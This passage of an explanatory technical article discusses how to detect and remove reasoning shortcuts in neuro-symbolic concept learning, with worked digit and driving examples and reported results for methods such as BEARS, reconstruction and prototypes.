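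A developer can also count how many different concept values the model ever outputs, which takes much less work because it needs no annotations. This count would have revealed the problem with DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the model used only about half of the ten digits, but it would not reveal a shortcut that only swaps the names of concepts.

Another test compares several networks that learned from the same labels but started from different random weights. If they all fit the labels but disagree about the concepts, at least one must have the concepts wrong. BEARS, a method that Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an ensemble of this kind. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes BEARS as informing users when a model is taking a shortcut and helping them choose which images to annotate, rather than trying to prevent shortcuts.

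Suppose five networks all assign the label "stop" to an image from example A that shows only a pedestrian. Two of them output (1, 0), two output (0, 1) and one outputs (1, 1). Averaging their distributions over whole concept vectors gives these vectors probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The average gives "stop" a probability of 1, but it shows that the labels do not determine the concepts. A single network with independent outputs cannot represent this average.

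Agreement among runs is much weaker evidence. In the exclusive-or task with a shared extractor, each run has about an even chance of flipping both bits, so five independent runs all agree only 6% of the time. But if training on some other task leads to the same shortcut in 95% of runs, all five networks learn it with probability 77%, and they then agree on every image. Systematic labelling errors can have this effect, because every network learns from the same faulty labels.

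A developer can also reuse the extractor with new rules or on new combinations of concepts, and check whether the predicted labels are correct. This needs no concept annotations, but it exposes only the shortcuts that produce wrong labels on the new task. In example A, suppose the extractor reports both a red light and a pedestrian whenever there is a pedestrian. It passes the car's test and also the ambulance's, because the ambulance has to stop for the pedestrian anyway.

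The size of a drop in label accuracy is also hard to interpret. When Bortolotti and colleagues switched the SDD-OIA driving task to the ambulance's rules, the label F1 of an ordinary neural network fell from 0.93 to 0.47, a larger drop than for either neuro-symbolic system. The label F1 of a network built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. Yet the concepts that the researchers extracted from these two networks had almost the same F1, 0.44 and 0.43, though the extraction itself may have introduced errors. A small drop is therefore not good evidence that a model has the right concepts.

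### Labels from a second task

If a test reveals a shortcut, or the count shows that one is possible, more labels of the same kind on the same combinations will not remove it, but labels that answer a different question about the same images may. In example B, the 60 valid mappings gave the right sums for a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2. The next table shows how many remain when the same two pairs have additional labels.

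| Labels on each pair | Valid mappings |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| Sum, and first digit minus second digit | 1 |

The sum and product of two digits determine which digits are present, but not which image shows which digit. The extractor can still swap 4 with 5, swap 2 with 3, or do both, because neither the sum nor the product depends on the order. Adding other labels that ignore the order would not help. The comparison alone removes fewer mappings than the product does, but it removes exactly the ones that the product leaves.

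New combinations can also resolve the ambiguity caused by the symmetry. If the data include a 4 paired with a 2, the sums alone leave 6 valid mappings, but the sums and products together leave only the identity, because swapping 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both would change the new pair's sum.

In example A, suppose each image has a label for the ambulance as well as the car. The ambulance's label depends only on whether there is a pedestrian. A red light without a pedestrian now has its own combination of labels, "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance, so the extractor must read it correctly. When there is a pedestrian, neither label depends on the traffic light, so the extractor can still output either (0, 1) or (1, 1). Two situations include a pedestrian, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the original 27 valid mappings remain.

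Extra labels can also speed up learning when there is no shortcut. In *chain-of-thought supervision*, training examples contain the intermediate steps of a solution as well as the answer, so an example rules out any hypothesis that gets either the answer or a step wrong. The elimination bound then uses the probability of a wrong answer or a wrong step, which is at least as large as the probability of a wrong answer alone, and the required number of examples falls in proportion. For the rule that returns the larger of two digits, it took 299 labelled pairs to have a 95% chance of exposing an extractor that reads every 0 as a 1. If the examples also record both digits, the error shows in the 19% of pairs that contain a 0, and 15 examples are enough for the same chance. For a shortcut, the probability rises from zero to a positive number if the shortcut gets any recorded step wrong. Recording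 a step that follows from the answer, such as whether a known sum is even, does not help.

### Asking for the right annotations

Annotating a concept directly is the surest way to fix its meaning, and the rules can reduce the number of annotations needed. In example B, one annotated image of a 4 also fixes the reading of 5, because the two must add up to 9. One annotated 3 also fixes the reading of 2, and together these two annotations reduce the 60 valid mappings to one. Annotating a 4 and a 5 instead would leave six, because the 4 already fixes the reading of 5.

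Takemura and colleagues derive general limits on the number of questions. Each question asks an annotator for the correct name of one group of images. With r possible names, m answers can distinguish at most rᵐ mappings. If there are V valid mappings, finding the intended one can therefore take at least

log V / log r questions, rounded up.

Asking about every group on which the valid mappings disagree is always enough. The limits are two and four questions both for example B and for the problem with the digits 0 to 3 and eight valid mappings, and two questions are enough in both cases. In the digit problem, the answer for 0 leaves two mappings, and the answer for 1 identifies the right one. The paper recommends asking about the group to which the remaining mappings give the largest number of different names.

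All this assumes that the extractor gives the same name to every image in a group, so that one annotated 4 determines how it reads all 4s. If the extractor is unrestricted, an annotation determines its output only for images with the same combination of concepts. When the label is the parity of 21 yes/no concepts, the annotator therefore has to cover all 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations. If the combinations are equally common and the annotator picks images at random, this takes about 32 million images on average. If each concept had its own extractor that responded to nothing else, two annotated images would be enough, one with all 21 concepts present and one with none.

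Takemura and colleagues also tested a repair procedure. It finds a shortcut, picks a group that the shortcut names wrongly, adds the correct name as a condition, and repeats this until no shortcut remains. When names could be shared, one annotation was enough for MNIST-XOR, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math, and two were enough for MNIST-EvenOdd. Kand-Logic needed 8 and BDD-OIA needed 21, which meant annotating every output, so the rules and artificial examples saved no annotation work in those two tasks.

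The procedure did not succeed on SDD-OIA or CLE4EVR within the limit of 100 rounds. A version that chose at random succeeded on CLE4EVR in 80% of runs but failed on both driving tasks. Takemura and colleagues attribute the SDD-OIA failure to weak constraints and note that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. But each round fixes an output that was not fixed before, so the procedure should finish after at most 21 rounds on SDD-OIA and 8 on CLE4EVR. The failures must therefore come from the implementation or the encoding, and they don't show that these tasks cannot be repaired.

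A developer might save money by using a large pre-trained model to annotate the concepts. As with labels, systematic errors are more serious than random ones. If the annotating model always misses people on bicycles, the extractor will learn to miss them too, and more annotations from that model will not help. Comparing the annotations with the labels catches only the mistakes that contradict a label. In example A, the annotation "no red light, no pedestrian" contradicts the label "stop", but mistaking a pedestrian for a red light does not. The check misses exactly those mistakes that would teach the extractor a shortcut. An audit that uses the same annotating model would also miss them, so at least the audit needs human annotations.

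### Reconstruction and the difficulty of training

*Reconstruction* requires no annotations. A second network, the decoder, redraws the image from the predicted concepts, and training penalises differences from the original. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a shortcut for example B that maps both 2 and 5 to 4. The decoder receives a 4 in both cases, so it can't redraw both digits correctly.

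The original shortcut for example B gives all four digits different names, so a decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever it receives a 4. Even if reconstruction excluded every mapping that merges digits, 36 of the 60 valid mappings would remain. Reconstruction would exclude nothing for the exclusive-or of two bits with a shared extractor, because the flipped reading carries as much information as the intended one. If the decoder also receives information about style, the network may pass the digit's shape through that channel and avoid the penalty.

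Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared reconstruction with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. These included annotating every image of a 4 or a 9, and adding an entropy term that discourages the network from relying on only a few digits. The table gives the concept F1.

| Added to training on labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
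| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Annotated 4s and 9s | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Annotated 4s and 9s, entropy term | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The count of valid mappings does not explain these results. For a shared extractor, the reading of 4 determines the readings of all the even digits, and the reading of 9 determines those of all the odd ones, so the annotations in the third row already leave the identity as the only valid mapping. Yet DeepProbLog scored 0.01. If the extractor did read each digit separately, the labels and annotations together contained enough information and training failed to use it. The improvement from the entropy term supports this explanation, because the term raised the score to 0.96 without adding information about which image shows which digit. Similarly, a ban on shared names would leave just one shortcut on this task, but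 with reconstruction the networks still never used seven of the ten digits. Removing the shortcuts from a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended concepts.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own method changes how the extractor uses a small number of annotated images. The network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes it. The *prototype* of a concept value is the average embedding of the annotated images with that value. To classify a new image, the extractor compares its embedding z with the prototypes:

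p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − prototype of c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − prototype of c′‖²), summed over all values c′ of the concept.

An image of a 4 is recognized as a 4 if its embedding lies close to that of the annotated 4. When the predicted label is wrong, training moves the embedding in a direction that depends on both the rules and the distances to the prototypes. In an ordinary extractor, an unannotated image affects training only through its label.

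For the two artificial tasks, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated one image per concept value. They compared prototypes with ordinary networks first trained on the same annotated images and more than 150 altered copies of them. For BDD-OIA, they annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts and made no copies. The table again gives the concept F1.

| Task and method | Labels only | Pre-training on annotated images | Prototypes |
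|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes made much better use of the annotations than pre-training did. On Kand-Logic, pre-training did almost as well as prototypes, so nearly all of the improvement came from the annotations themselves. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute this to the uniform appearance of the shapes and colours. DeepProbLog's score on Kand-Logic with prototypes fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept value had no annotated example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

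The result on the driving task is much weaker. Prototypes raised the concept F1 from 0.08 to 0.16, but the standard deviations (0.13 and 0.15) are larger than this improvement. The share of concept combinations that the model never output fell clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, so the extractor merged fewer situations. But it still recognised most concepts poorly, even with 2,646 individual annotations (126 × 21).

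Andolfi and Giunchiglia's theory may explain the difference. They prove that annotating a few examples can exclude as many shortcuts as annotating every image that shares those examples' concept values, provided that all images with the same value lie closest to the same prototype. This condition is close to He and Li's assumption that the extractor already groups images by concept. That assumption suits handwritten digits and simple coloured shapes much better than street scenes, where a pedestrian may occupy only a small part of the picture.
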